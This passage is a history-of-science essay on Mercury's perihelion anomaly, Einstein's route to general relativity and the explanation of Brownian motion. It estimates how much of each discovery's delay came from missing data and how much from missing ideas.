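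Both men relied on timings of when Mercury entered and left the face of the Sun during transits. Le Verrier wrote that the case for the extra advance rested on these timings alone. Asaph Hall quoted him in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* in 1894 and wished for a check by other methods, though he didn't doubt the result. The next year, in *The Elements of the Four Inner Planets and the Fundamental Constants*, Newcomb combined the transits with 62,030 other observations of the Sun and planets, made at 13 observatories from 1750 onward. Mercury's extra advance was about 20 times its estimated error.

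Besides the discrepancy in Mercury's perihelion, Newcomb identified three weaker ones, in the tilt of Venus's orbit, the perihelion of Mars and the shape of Mercury's orbit. These three faded as measurements improved, but in 1895 nobody knew that they would. An astronomer of the time could reasonably look for a single cause of all four, and unseen matter was a better candidate than a change in the law of gravity.

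### The rival explanations

In 1846 Le Verrier had used oddities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune there. Sheehan and Misch describe how he applied the same assumption to Mercury. In his report, which PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't* quotes, he proposed a planet or a group of smaller ones inside Mercury's orbit. The supposed planet was named Vulcan. John Couch Adams, who had also predicted Neptune, thought that only unseen matter near the Sun could account for the advance, according to a passage reprinted in the *History of the Royal Astronomical Society*.

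Several people then reported seeing Vulcan. A French doctor named Lescarbault did so in 1859, and two American astronomers, James Watson and Lewis Swift, reported planets near the Sun in 1878. The writer Tom Levenson told National Geographic (2015) that such sightings continued for about 20 years and fooled professionals as well as amateurs. Nobody could confirm any of them. Newcomb concluded that a single planet heavy enough to explain Mercury's motion could not have gone unseen for so long. A ring of small bodies might have escaped notice, but it would also have tilted the orbits of Mercury and Venus, and the observed tilts didn't fit any plausible ring.

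A slightly flattened Sun would also turn Mercury's orbit. Newcomb calculated that the flattening would have to be a little over half an arcsecond to explain the discrepancy. German observers had measured the Sun's disk carefully around the transits of Venus in 1874 and 1882 and had found no bulge at the equator.

Hall proposed to change the law of gravity instead. In Newton's law the force falls off as the distance to the power 2, and this is what keeps an undisturbed ellipse from turning. If the power is 2 + δ, with δ very small, a nearly circular orbit advances by a fraction δ/2 of a full turn each time around. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century and a full turn is 1,296,000 arcseconds, so an advance of 43 requires

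δ = 2 × 43 ÷ (415 × 1,296,000) = 0.00000016.

Hall's exponent was therefore 2.00000016. Newcomb found it provisionally acceptable, and simpler than laws in which the force depends on the planet's speed. The exponent also gives definite predictions for the other planets. The table compares these predictions with those of general relativity, which nobody had yet thought of, and with the excess advances derived from Newcomb's 1895 figures.

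| Planet | Observed excess | Hall's law | General relativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 41 ± 2 | 43 | 43 |
| Venus | −7 ± 37 | 17 | 9 |
| Earth | 6 ± 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Mars | 8 ± 4 | 6 | 1 |

Venus and the Earth have such round orbits that nobody could locate their perihelia well. Mars gives a better test, and its orbit fits Hall's law better than Einstein's. Together, the last three rows provide about 1.6 bits of evidence for Hall's law over Einstein's, or odds of 3 to 1. But Hall's exponent would also turn the Moon's orbit by about an extra 140 arcseconds per century, and by 1903 the mathematician Ernest Brown had calculated the Moon's motion precisely enough to rule out Hall's law.

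In 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger again attributed the discrepancy to unseen matter, this time dust. Astronomers already agreed that some dust lay near the plane of the planets, because sunlight reflected from it makes a faint glow, the zodiacal light. Seeliger chose densities for the dust that accounted for Mercury's motion and the smaller discrepancies too, more than general relativity would later explain. Newcomb had already pointed out that a planet moving through dust, rather than around it, has its perihelion pushed backward, and that dust near the plane of the planets would shift the tilt of their orbits the wrong way. In 1915 the astronomer Erwin Freundlich, an ally of Einstein, published a criticism of Seeliger's account. The dust also turned out to have far too little mass to explain the discrepancies.

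Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, came closest to the right number. In 1898 he assumed that gravity travels at a finite speed and derived a formula for the advance of an orbit. Using Mercury's observed advance, he calculated that speed as about 305,000 kilometers per second, close to the speed of light. His formula is the same as the one Einstein published 17 years later, but physicists could not validly derive it from Gerber's assumption. He had divided the usual expression for gravity by (1 − v/c)², where v is the speed at which the bodies separate and c is the speed of light. He gave no convincing reason for the square, without which the advance would have been 14 arcseconds instead of 43. Special relativity later made the fit worse, because it makes fast bodies harder to accelerate, which would add about 7 arcseconds and bring Gerber's total to 50.

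N. T. Roseveare devoted a whole book to these rivals in 1982, and it is the history that specialists still cite.

### How much one number could tell

Le Verrier's discovery was strong evidence that the accepted picture of the solar system was missing something, but weak evidence about what was missing. Suppose a wrong theory is equally likely to predict any advance between 0 and 100 arcseconds. If astronomers accept anything from 40 to 50, one wrong theory in ten will pass by luck, so a correct prediction provides only about three bits of evidence. An explanation with an adjustable part gains even less support, and astronomers could adjust Vulcan's mass, Hall's exponent or the density of Seeliger's dust to fit Mercury's orbit.

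The size of the number was a clue, though. The strength of the Sun's gravity at Mercury can be expressed as a pure number, GM/ac², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, a is Mercury's average distance from the Sun and c is the speed of light. It comes to about 2.5 parts in 100 million. If the orbit turned by that fraction of a circle each time around, it would advance about 14 arcseconds per century, about a third of the observed figure. In 1882 this might have led a careful reasoner to suspect that the speed of light had something to do with gravity, though Gerber's formula shows that the suspicion would have settled little.

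### Where the 43 arcseconds come from

General relativity gives the extra advance in each orbit, in radians, as

6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²),

where e is the eccentricity, a measure of how elongated the ellipse is. For Mercury the calculation goes as follows:

- GM for the Sun is 1.327 × 10²⁰ m³/s², so the top line is 2.501 × 10²¹.
- With a = 5.791 × 10¹⁰ m and e = 0.2056, a(1 − e²) is 5.546 × 10¹⁰ m. Multiplying by c², which is 8.988 × 10¹⁶ m²/s², gives 4.985 × 10²⁷.
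- The quotient is 5.018 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit.
- Mercury takes 87.97 days to go around, so it completes 415.2 orbits in a century, and 415.2 × 0.1035 is 43.0 arcseconds.

The advance arises because the Sun's pull at close range is slightly stronger than Newton's law predicts. Einstein's equation for the shape of the orbit adds one term to Newton's, proportional to 1/r³, where r is the distance to the Sun. The planet therefore moves through slightly more than a full circle between one perihelion and the next.

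Einstein printed the formula in another form, 24π³a²/(T²c²(1 − e²)), where T is the time of one orbit. This form doesn't include the Sun's mass, because the size and period of an orbit already determine it. Astronomers had all the remaining values in their tables by 1882. The formula also has nothing that can be adjusted, unlike the explanations based on Vulcan, the new exponent and the dust.

### Einstein's route

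In 1905 Einstein published special relativity, in which nothing travels faster than light. This conflicts with Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance. Two years later Einstein realized that someone falling freely feels no weight, so gravity in a small room has the same effects as acceleration. He called this the equivalence principle. Explaining Mercury's advance was one of his goals from the start. On December 24, 1907, he wrote to a friend that he hoped a new theory of gravity would do so, according to the Einstein Papers Project's *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury*.

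In 1908 the mathematician Hermann Minkowski combined space and time into a single four-dimensional geometry, spacetime. Einstein came to think that matter curves spacetime. To express this in equations, he needed Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces, which Riemann had presented in a lecture in 1854, and tensor calculus, a method for writing laws that keep the same form in any coordinates. Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had set out tensor calculus in 1900. Einstein learned about this mathematics in 1912 from his friend Marcel Grossmann, and in 1913 they published a first attempt at a theory, usually called the *Entwurf* (German for "outline").

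That June, Einstein and another friend, Michele Besso, calculated what the *Entwurf* theory predicted for Mercury. About 50 pages of their notes survive. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) transcribes and explains 14 of the most important pages, drawing partly on a 1993 study by John Earman and Janssen. Einstein first got an advance of 1,821 arcseconds per century, more than three times the advance caused by all the other planets together, and wrote beside it that he had checked the figure independently. He had made the Earth's volume ten times too large, which made the Sun's mass ten times too large. Because the formula squares that mass, his result was 100 times too large. Besso seems to have found the error. The corrected answer was 18 arcseconds, 5/12 of the value general relativity later gave.

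Einstein did not give up the theory. He and Besso looked for other effects that might account for the missing 25 arcseconds or so. They tried the Sun's rotation, but its effect was much too small and in the wrong direction. Einstein kept quiet about the result of 18 arcseconds. Janssen and Renn think this was perfectly rational, because a result of 1,800 would have refuted the theory, while 18 was only disappointing. Johannes Droste, a Dutch physicist, published the figure of 18 in December 1914.

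Two other mistakes kept Einstein attached to the *Entwurf* theory. He had persuaded himself, by what historians call the hole argument, that no acceptable law of gravity could keep the same form in all coordinates. He also wanted his equations to treat a rotating room as equivalent to one at rest in a gravitational field, and wrongly believed that they did. His 1913 check contained stray factors of two and a wrong sign, errors that Janssen and Renn suspect came from wishful thinking. Besso warned him about the problem in August 1913, but Einstein accepted the failure only in September 1915.

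In November 1915 Einstein gave the Prussian Academy of Sciences a new paper almost every week. The November 18 paper derived 43 arcseconds for Mercury, compared with an observed 45 ± 5. He told a colleague years later that the result had given him heart palpitations. The final equations followed on November 25. MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion* explains that the last change affects only places where matter is present, so it left the Mercury result intact. The mathematician David Hilbert, who was working on the same problem, marveled at how quickly Einstein could calculate, but Einstein had practiced on the same problem two years earlier and didn't mention it.

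In the same paper, Einstein acknowledged that astronomers had found excess advances of 11 arcseconds for the Earth and 9 for Mars, where his theory gave 4 and 1. He gave the observed figures little weight because the orbits are nearly circular. He also doubled his earlier prediction for how far the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight, from 0.85 to 1.7 arcseconds.

### Whether Einstein used Mercury only as a check

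Yudkowsky's claim that a great reasoner needs little data relies on this story. In *Einstein's Speed*, he treated Mercury as only a final check and wrote that Einstein made no mistakes along the way that needed more experimental evidence to correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the comments that Einstein had taken a long detour from 1913 to 1915 because of the hole argument, and that one of the main reasons he turned back was that his prediction for Mercury was too small by a factor of two. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

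The letters and notes mostly support Aaronson. Einstein listed the 18 arcseconds among his reasons for dropping the *Entwurf* theory in a letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld on November 28, 1915. But by then he had already calculated 43 arcseconds with his new equations, and he had known about the 18 for more than two years. His discovery about rotation came first and required no astronomy. Mercury probably did less to turn him against the *Entwurf* theory than Aaronson's comment implies, and much more to assure him that the new equations were right.

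Einstein's later view matched Yudkowsky's original version of the claim. In 1952 he told the physicist Max Born that the equations of general relativity would be convincing even if light did not bend and Mercury's perihelion did not move. But he said this after the tests had succeeded, and in 1913 he had also found the *Entwurf* equations convincing, which he later abandoned.

If 5 arcseconds is the typical error in the observed 45, the evidence favors a theory that predicts 43 over one that predicts 18 by about 21 bits. This holds only for someone who is sure that nothing else moves the orbit, which is why Einstein and Besso looked for other effects. Relativistic theories of gravity also made very different predictions. A simpler theory that the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had in 1913 predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn backward by about 7 arcseconds. The observed value was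 therefore very useful for choosing among the few new laws that fit Einstein's principles, although it was nearly useless for deciding whether a new law or a cloud of dust was responsible.

This weakens the claim that Einstein reached general relativity by thought alone. It does less to weaken the claim that he could have reached it sooner, because the observation he needed was already 31 years old in 1913. A bad argument and some algebra mistakes held him up from 1913 to 1915.

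### Dyson's missed opportunities

In *Missed Opportunities* (1972), the physicist Freeman Dyson applies the same idea to a period 40 years earlier. James Clerk Maxwell published his equations for electricity, magnetism and light in 1865. Dyson argues that if mathematicians had studied these equations as thoroughly as their predecessors had studied Newton's, they would have discovered special relativity in the nineteenth century.

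The argument depends on a mismatch that anyone could have found in the equations. Suppose a second observer moves past the first at speed u. In Newton's mechanics, a position x and a time t for the first observer become x − ut and t for the second, and the laws of motion keep their form. Maxwell's equations do not keep their form under that change, but they do if x becomes β(x − ut) and t becomes β(t − ux/c²), where c is the speed of light and β is 1/√(1 − u²/c²). At everyday speeds, u/c is tiny and β is almost 1, so the second rule gives almost the same results as the first.

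Minkowski pointed out in 1908 that the second set of rules is mathematically simpler. A mathematician with no interest in experiments might therefore have guessed that nature follows it everywhere. Nobody did, and he joked that mathematics was left with "staircase-wit", the clever reply thought of on the way out.

Dyson gives several reasons for the failure. Maxwell modestly introduced his work to a scientific audience in 1870 as just another theory that he preferred. Most physicists thought the theory speculative until Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in the 1880s. Mathematicians were busy with other subjects, and it didn't suit their tastes. The Oxford mathematician Henry Smith did tell his colleagues in 1873 that Maxwell's book would open a vast new field, but he was 46 and left the work to younger people, who didn't take it up.

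Dyson sees another missed chance in Minkowski's own lecture. The complete rules for Maxwell's equations, which also allow shifts in space and time, are a limiting case of a still simpler set that describes an expanding, curved universe. Someone who took Minkowski's reasoning one step further could have proposed curved spacetime in 1908 and made Einstein's work much easier. Dyson concedes that this is easy to see in hindsight. The curvature would have been the same everywhere, so the proposal would still have lacked the main idea of general relativity, that matter determines how much spacetime curves.

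His case for special relativity is better, but it concerns only whether someone could have proposed the theory earlier. A physicist in 1865 could reasonably explain the mismatch by supposing that Maxwell's equations might hold only for someone at rest in the ether, the substance that was thought to carry light waves. The evidence against that came later, most importantly in 1887, when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. A mathematician who preferred the simpler rules in 1865 would have been right, but would have had little evidence to persuade a colleague who preferred the ether.

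### How much of the wait was for data

Tracing the ingredients back gives this list:

| Ingredient | In print | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies of any mass fall alike | 1687 | Newton's pendulum experiments |
| Mercury's anomaly | 1859, improved in 1882 | Timings of transits |
| Maxwell's equations | 1865 | Experiments on electricity and magnetism, the last important one in 1856 |
| Riemann's geometry | 1868 | Mathematics alone |
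| Tensor calculus | 1900 | Mathematics alone |
| Special relativity | 1905 | Reasoning from Maxwell's equations, with support from the ether experiment of 1887 |
| The equivalence principle | 1907 | Reasoning from the way bodies fall |
| Minkowski's spacetime | 1908 | Mathematics applied to special relativity |

The earliest feasible date for the discovery is 1908, when the last of these prerequisites was in print. A contemporary could have preceded Einstein by seven years at most, and Einstein spent most of those years working on the problem himself.

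A much better reasoner could perhaps have proposed general relativity in 1865, because every later entry except the improved figure for Mercury is either mathematics or reasoning from facts already on record. The theory would have given 43 arcseconds, close enough to Le Verrier's 38 to be interesting. The reasoner would probably have needed Newcomb's figure of 1882, the ether experiment of 1887 and Hertz's demonstration of radio waves by 1888 to have good grounds for the theory.

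Even then, it could not have ruled out dust near the Sun. Most physicists waited for the eclipse of 1919, when British astronomers photographed stars near the darkened Sun and found that their light bends by about the amount Einstein had predicted. Freundlich had already tried to measure the bending on plates that the Lick Observatory in California had taken at earlier eclipses while searching for Vulcan, but the plates weren't good enough. Some of the lenses used in 1919, however, were of a type available since about 1890, so someone who had the theory could have asked for the photographs a generation earlier.

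Einstein's explanation came in 1915, 56 years after Le Verrier's announcement in 1859. If proposing the theory is enough, missing data account for the 6 years up to 1865, leaving 50 years of headroom. If the reasoner also needed good grounds for taking the theory seriously, missing data account for the 29 years up to 1888, leaving 27.

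## Brownian motion, 1827 to 1909

Brownian motion is the constant jitter of tiny particles in a liquid. People suggested the right explanation early but had no figure to test it with, unlike the astronomers who had a precise figure for Mercury's extra motion but too many explanations for it. The delay lasted 82 years, from Robert Brown's first observations in 1827 to the measurements that the French physicist Jean Perrin published in 1909.

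### What Brown ruled out

Brown was studying how pollen fertilizes plants. In June 1827 he looked at pollen from a wildflower, *Clarkia pulchella*, through a single-lens microscope. The grains held oblong particles, six to eight micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) long, that moved about in the water. *What Brown saw and you can too* (2010) quotes his remark that pollen from newly burst anthers also held much smaller round particles "in rapid oscillatory motion".

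Brown first suspected that he had found the basic units of living matter. He then tested plants that had been dead for a century, followed by window glass, granite and a chip of the Sphinx. Everything he could grind finely enough moved in the same way, so the motion was not caused by life.

In 1829 Brown did two more experiments, which Coko describes in *Controlling the Invisible*. He shook water containing particles into almond oil, breaking the water into droplets so small that some held a single particle. Such a droplet would have dried up in less than a minute in air, but in the oil it lasted more than an hour, and the lone particle moved as much as ever. This ruled out evaporation and forces between particles as causes of the motion. Brown also attached tiny drops of oil to the surface of water drops. The oil stayed almost still while the particles inside the water kept moving, so the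 cause was not at the surface.

Jan Ingen-Housz saw the motion before Brown did. *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"* (Duplantier, 2007) quotes Ingen-Housz, who in 1784 watched charcoal dust move in a drop of alcohol. He attributed the motion to evaporation and did not investigate further. Counting from his observation would make the delay 125 years, but it was Brown who found that all fine particles move this way and never stop, which was the fact that needed explaining.

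### The molecular suggestion and Nägeli's objection

Other observers soon disputed the facts. The French physiologist François Raspail listed ordinary causes in 1829, including the rumble of city streets and the movements of the observer's hands. Giuseppe Botto reported in 1840 that particles of glass and granite did not move like those from plants. Felix Dujardin found in 1843 that heat made the motion livelier, but William Stanley Jevons concluded in the 1870s that heat weakened it and that electricity caused it. Jevons had compared how quickly particles settled in hot and cold water, which was a poor test because hot water is thinner and particles sink faster in it however much they jitter.

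Meanwhile, several people proposed that the liquid's molecules caused the motion. Christian Wiener did so in 1863, after ruling out the other causes, but his theory also relied on vibrating atoms of ether. Giovanni Cantoni wrote in 1867 that molecules of the liquid strike each particle from every side. Between 1877 and 1880, a group of Belgian Jesuits connected the motion with the kinetic theory of heat, in which heat is the random motion of molecules. One of them, Ignace Carbonnelle, explained why only small particles jitter. The molecules' impacts even out on a large surface, but on a small one they leave a net push that keeps changing in strength and direction.

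Collisions with water molecules do cause Brownian motion, but in 1879 the Swiss botanist Karl von Nägeli published an objection that many found convincing. A single water molecule hitting a particle one micrometer across changes the particle's speed by only about 0.03 micrometers per second, far too little to see. Enormous numbers of molecules hit the particle from all sides, so Nägeli expected their effects to cancel.

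The Polish physicist Marian von Smoluchowski answered Nägeli's argument in 1906 by comparing him to a gambler who believes that he can never lose more than one stake, however long he plays. Wins and losses in a coin-tossing game cancel on average over many games, but rarely exactly in any one game. The average gap between them after n tosses is √(2n/π) stakes, or about 8 after 100 tosses and 800 after a million. A particle in water receives roughly 10²⁰ blows a second, so the imbalance would be billions of times larger than one blow if friction with the water did not keep slowing the particle.

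Abraham de Moivre had worked out this kind of coin-tossing arithmetic in the 1730s. Nägeli's objection stood for 27 years because nobody applied an idea that had been in print for more than a century.

### Gouy's observations

The French physicist Louis Georges Gouy tried harder than anyone before him to rule out outside causes. From 1888 he reported observations he had made in a basement, with a dish of mercury beside the microscope. The slightest tremor would have rippled the mercury, but it lay still while the particles kept moving. He put the sample in a water bath to even out its temperature, changed the lighting, and applied magnets and electric currents. The motion depended only on the size of the particles, the temperature, and the liquid's viscosity (how thick it is). Gouy concluded that agitation inside the liquid caused the motion, and physicists began to take the subject seriously.

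According to Duplantier, though, Gouy seems to have thought that molecules could cause the motion only if they moved in partly organized groups about a micrometer across. Historians also disagree about how much he settled. In *The case of Brownian motion* (1990), Maiocchi objects to histories in which the careful observers all agreed, and thinks that Mary Jo Nye's well-known book makes Gouy's results look too clear-cut. Stephen Brush, Nye and Maiocchi have all held that the nineteenth-century experiments were less rigorous than the later ones. Coko replies that the experimenters were careful by the standards of their day. They varied one circumstance at a time, which could rule out causes but could not show that invisible molecules produced the motion.

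Coko makes a good case for the experimenters, but careful people had contradicted one another about heat, electricity and the behavior of powdered rock, and a reader in 1880 could not have told which of them to believe. Part of Gouy's contribution was therefore to supply missing data.

### Exner's speeds

In 1900 the Austrian Felix Exner measured how fast the particles move. As *Diffusion coefficient of a Brownian particle in equilibrium and nonequilibrium* (2022) notes, he confirmed that particles move more when they are smaller or the liquid is warmer. But his figures seemed to refute the molecular explanation. In kinetic theory, a visible particle has the same average kinetic energy as a molecule, because collisions share energy equally. A particle one micrometer across should then travel at about 4,000 micrometers per second, but Exner measured about 3.

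His results for temperature looked wrong too. *The concept of velocity in the history of Brownian motion* (2020) reports that the line through them reached zero motion at −20 °C, whereas kinetic theory would put it at absolute zero, −273 °C. This is probably partly because water thickens as it cools, which slows the particles further.

Exner measured a speed, and Einstein's theory explains why that was a mistake. His eyesight and microscope had no serious faults.

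### Einstein's derivation

Einstein (1905), in *On the Motion of Small Particles Suspended in Liquids at Rest*, did not set out to explain Brown's observations. He wanted a test of whether molecules exist, and he predicted that if they do, small particles in a liquid must visibly move. He added that this might be Brownian motion, but that his information about it was too imprecise for him to judge. The argument has six steps:

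1. Particles floating in a liquid behave like the molecules of a thin gas. If there are n of them per cubic meter, they exert a pressure nRT/N on a barrier that holds them back but lets the liquid through. R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature, and N is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole (18 grams of water, for example). The Dutch chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff had found this law of osmotic pressure for dissolved substances. Einstein showed that kinetic theory extends it to particles large enough to see.
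2. Imagine that a steady force F pushes every particle to the right. The particles crowd together on that side until their pressure balances the force: nF = (RT/N) × dn/dx, where dn/dx is how steeply n rises from left to right.
3. The force also keeps the particles drifting. By Stokes's law of friction, a ball of radius a in a liquid of viscosity η drifts at a speed of F/(6πηa). So nF/(6πηa) particles cross each square meter to the right every second.
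4. Random motion carries particles back toward the emptier side at a rate of D × dn/dx. D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly they spread out. In a steady state the two flows are equal, so nF/(6πηa) = D × dn/dx.
5. Dividing this equation by the one in step 2 removes n, dn/dx and the imaginary force, and leaves D = RT/(6πηaN).
6. Now follow one particle through many short intervals, each long enough for its next move to be independent of the last. Moves to the left and right are equally likely, so they average zero, but their squares add up. The average square of the distance x moved in one direction therefore grows in proportion to the time t, and solving the equation for diffusion gives the rate: ⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt.

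If matter were continuous instead of made of molecules, N would be infinite, D would be zero and the particles would stay still. The formula also makes it possible to count molecules using a microscope, because everything in it except N can be measured with a ruler, a clock and a thermometer or looked up in a table of viscosities.

Einstein's example was a particle one micrometer across in water at 17 °C:

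- The radius a is 5 × 10⁻⁷ m and he took η as 0.00135 Pa·s, so 6πηa is 1.27 × 10⁻⁸.
- RT is 8.314 × 290, or 2,411 joules per mole.
- With N at 6 × 10²³, D is 2,411 ÷ (1.27 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10²³), or 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ m²/s.
- After one second ⟨x²⟩ is 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ m². Its square root is 0.8 micrometers, a typical displacement.
- A minute is 60 times longer, so the displacement is √60 times greater, about 6 micrometers.

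(The viscosity he used belongs to water at about 9.5 °C. The right one would give 0.9 micrometers in a second.)

### Why the speeds meant nothing

Because the displacement grows with the square root of the time, dividing it by the time gives a different speed for every interval. For Einstein's particle the results are:

| Interval between sightings | Typical displacement (micrometers) | Apparent speed (micrometers per second) |
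|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 0.1 |
| 1 second | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1/10 second | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1/100 second | 0.08 | 8 |

Exner's speed of about 3 micrometers per second is consistent with measuring the particle's displacement over intervals of roughly a tenth of a second, which may simply be how fast an eye can follow a jittering speck. The particle's actual average speed is about 4,000 micrometers per second, but friction and new molecular collisions change its direction within a ten-millionth of a second, before it has moved much farther than the width of an atom. No microscope of the time could follow such a path.

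Physicists took a while to accept this. In 1906 the Swedish chemist Theodor Svedberg published speeds for much smaller particles. He compared them with Einstein's theory, and Einstein replied that a speed measured in this way did not match "any objective property of the motion".

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had found the same problem in 1854. As Duplantier explains, following Brush, Thomson showed that the delay of a telegraph signal grows with the square of the cable's length, so observers using cables of different lengths would report different "velocities" for electricity. His mathematics was almost the same as Einstein's. Someone who had read Thomson and applied his result to Brownian motion could have recognized the problem nearly half a century before Exner's work.

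### Sutherland and Smoluchowski

William Sutherland, a physicist in Melbourne, was the first to derive the formula for D. He presented it at a congress in New Zealand in January 1904, but the printed version accidentally omitted Avogadro's number. The correct formula appeared in the *Philosophical Magazine* in 1905, shortly before Einstein's paper on particles. Sutherland wanted to find the masses of large molecules such as albumin, the protein in egg white, and buried the formula in a long calculation about them.

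Letters from 1903 show that Einstein and his friend Besso were discussing Sutherland's work, and Duplantier wonders whether a 1902 paper by Sutherland gave Einstein the idea of applying Stokes's law to molecules.

Smoluchowski modeled the individual collisions, treating the particle's path as a long series of random changes in direction. He published in 1906, after Einstein, but said he had reached his results some years earlier. His approximations made ⟨x²⟩ too large by a factor of 64/27, and Svedberg's measurements seemed at first to support the wrong factor. In 1908 the French physicist Paul Langevin reported that Smoluchowski's method gives Einstein's formula when the approximations are corrected.

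### Perrin's measurements

Perrin made his particles from gamboge, a yellow tree resin that painters use. He sorted the grains by size in a centrifuge, then used them to find Avogadro's number in several ways.

One way to measure Avogadro's number, N, did not require tracking the grains. If grains in water behave like gas molecules, they should thin out with height as the atmosphere does, but over a far shorter distance. Perrin found that the number of grains 0.212 micrometers in radius halved about every 30 micrometers of height. Each grain weighed 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons more than the water it displaced. The number of grains halves over a height of RT × 0.693 ÷ (N × excess weight), so N is 2,437 × 0.693 ÷ (8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 3 × 10⁻⁵), or about 7 × 10²³.

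For the second method, Perrin's coworker Chaudesaigues marked the positions of grains at regular intervals and applied Einstein's formula. This also gave about 7 × 10²³. In 1909 Perrin measured the rotation of the grains, for which Einstein had derived a similar formula, and got about 6.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

The agreement between the two values of N was strong evidence. If a wrong theory could have given any value between 10²⁰ and 10²⁶, with each power of ten equally likely, the chance that its second value would fall within 10% of the first would be about 1 in 70. A match therefore provides about six bits of evidence. The rotation measurements and the older estimates from gases added more evidence, and most of the remaining skeptics changed their minds.

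In 1908 Victor Henri filmed particles and found that a little acid slowed them by a factor of about nine, which Einstein's formula could not explain. The historian Peter Clark writes that Perrin repeated the work and got different results, but Maiocchi finds that Clark's account leaves the episode almost incomprehensible.

Experiment also exposed an error by Einstein. In his doctoral thesis he had calculated how much small balls suspended in a liquid raise its viscosity. For balls filling a fraction φ of the volume, his formula gave a fractional increase of φ. Perrin's student Jacques Bancelin measured about 3.9φ, though his published figure was 2.9φ. Einstein checked his algebra, found nothing wrong and asked his own student Ludwig Hopf to look again. Hopf found the mistake, and the correct result was 2.5φ. More careful calculation could have avoided the mistake without an experiment, but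 Bancelin's measurement prompted the search for it.

### An idea before the data

People watched Brownian motion for almost 80 years without recording the quantity that could explain it, the particles' displacement over a known time. According to *The concept of velocity in the history of Brownian motion*, nobody measured this before Einstein's paper. The measurement was not hard. In 1827 the French botanist Adolphe Brongniart tried to draw pollen particles with a camera lucida, a device for tracing what a microscope shows, but complained that they wouldn't keep still long enough. Had he marked their positions every 30 seconds instead, he would have had the kind of data that Chaudesaigues collected in 1908.

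The displacement data were missing because researchers lacked the idea of measuring displacement. In the case of Mercury, by contrast, astronomers recorded the useful number long before they had the theory. A reasoner limited to the libraries of 1900 could have found Exner's speeds, but could not have used them for a proper test without the time intervals over which they were measured.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend doubted that anyone without kinetic theory could have seen that Brownian motion threatens the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out getting endless work from the heat of a single body. Coko cites Jevons as a counterexample. After comparing fresh suspensions with ones he had kept for up to nine years, Jevons, without using kinetic theory, called the motion "the best approach yet discovered to perpetual motion". So observers could recognize that the motion was important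 without the theory, though they needed it to know what to measure.

Relying on a theory to choose the data also has a drawback. Maiocchi describes how the German physicist Max Seddig, who measured the effect of temperature in 1907 and 1908, looked for faults in his apparatus when his results disagreed with Einstein's formula. He found real faults, but an experimenter who looks for errors only when results disagree with the theory will tend to confirm it. This is why Perrin's count of grains at different heights mattered so much, since it tested the same molecular theory without using the displacement formula.

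### The earliest feasible date

These are the main ingredients of the explanation:

| Ingredient | In print | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| All fine particles jitter | 1828 | Observation |
| Stokes's law | 1851 | Reasoning from the mechanics of fluids |
| Law of diffusion | 1855 | Experiments with salt, and the mathematics of heat flow from 1822 |
| Equal sharing of energy | 1860 for gases, about 1870 more generally | Reasoning from mechanics |
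| Rough size of molecules | 1865 | Measurements on gases |
| Van 't Hoff's law | By 1887 | Measurements of osmotic pressure |
| Ultramicroscope | 1903 | New instrument |

The ultramicroscope shows particles too small for an ordinary microscope by the light they scatter. It revived interest in Brownian motion but was not essential, because Perrin's grains were visible without it. Van 't Hoff's law was not essential either, because Einstein derived it from kinetic theory and Langevin did not use it in 1908.

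Langevin wrote down Newton's law of motion for a particle subject to Stokes's friction and a random push. He multiplied the equation by the particle's position and averaged over many particles, which removes the random push because it is equally likely to point either way. Once the motion settles, this gives m⟨v²⟩ = 3πηa × ⟨x²⟩/t, where m is the particle's mass and v is its speed in one direction. Equal sharing of energy makes the left side RT/N, and Einstein's formula follows in one line. The derivation uses nothing later than about 1870, so that is the earliest feasible date for the theory, 35 years before Einstein published it.

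The mathematics of random motion doesn't make this date earlier. In 1880 the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele described a process made of independent random steps while studying errors of measurement. In 1900 Louis Bachelier used the same kind of process for prices on the Paris stock exchange and found that the expected change grows with the square root of time. His university set him a second topic for his doctorate, the motion of a ball through a viscous fluid. Duplantier points out that the two halves of the doctorate together contained the equations needed for Brownian motion, but neither Bachelier nor his supervisor, Henri Poincaré, combined them, although Poincaré lectured on Brownian motion in 1904. But Langevin's derivation needs only averages, so the mathematics was not the obstacle.

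Nye better explains the wait before 1860 by noting that most earlier theories pictured atoms as nearly static, held in place by forces. But this was also a shortage of ideas. Daniel Bernoulli had explained gas pressure by flying molecules in 1738, and the equations for viscous fluids and the spread of heat were in print by 1822. A much better reasoner might have combined these as soon as Brown had ruled out evaporation and life as causes in 1829. Many physicists still regarded heat as a fluid then, so the idea would have seemed unlikely at first.

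Confirming the explanation would have required new measurements, but only with a microscope, a watch and a way of marking positions, all of which Brongniart's generation had. If the measurements had taken five years, the explanation could have been confirmed by about 1834, avoiding 75 of the 82 years of delay. This estimate assumes a reasoner who could run experiments or persuade someone else to run them.

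Someone relying only on published work would have had to wait longer, though perhaps not until 1908. Einstein's thesis derived Avogadro's number from published figures for sugar solutions, including a diffusion rate measured by the chemist Thomas Graham, who died in 1869. After Hopf's correction, the sugar data gave 6.56 × 10²³, closer to the modern value than Perrin's main results. Someone could thus have used published data to show that molecules exist, calculate their size and predict how far they should make a particle wander in a minute. Testing that prediction still required observing particles.

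## The fit of the continents, 1596 to 1968

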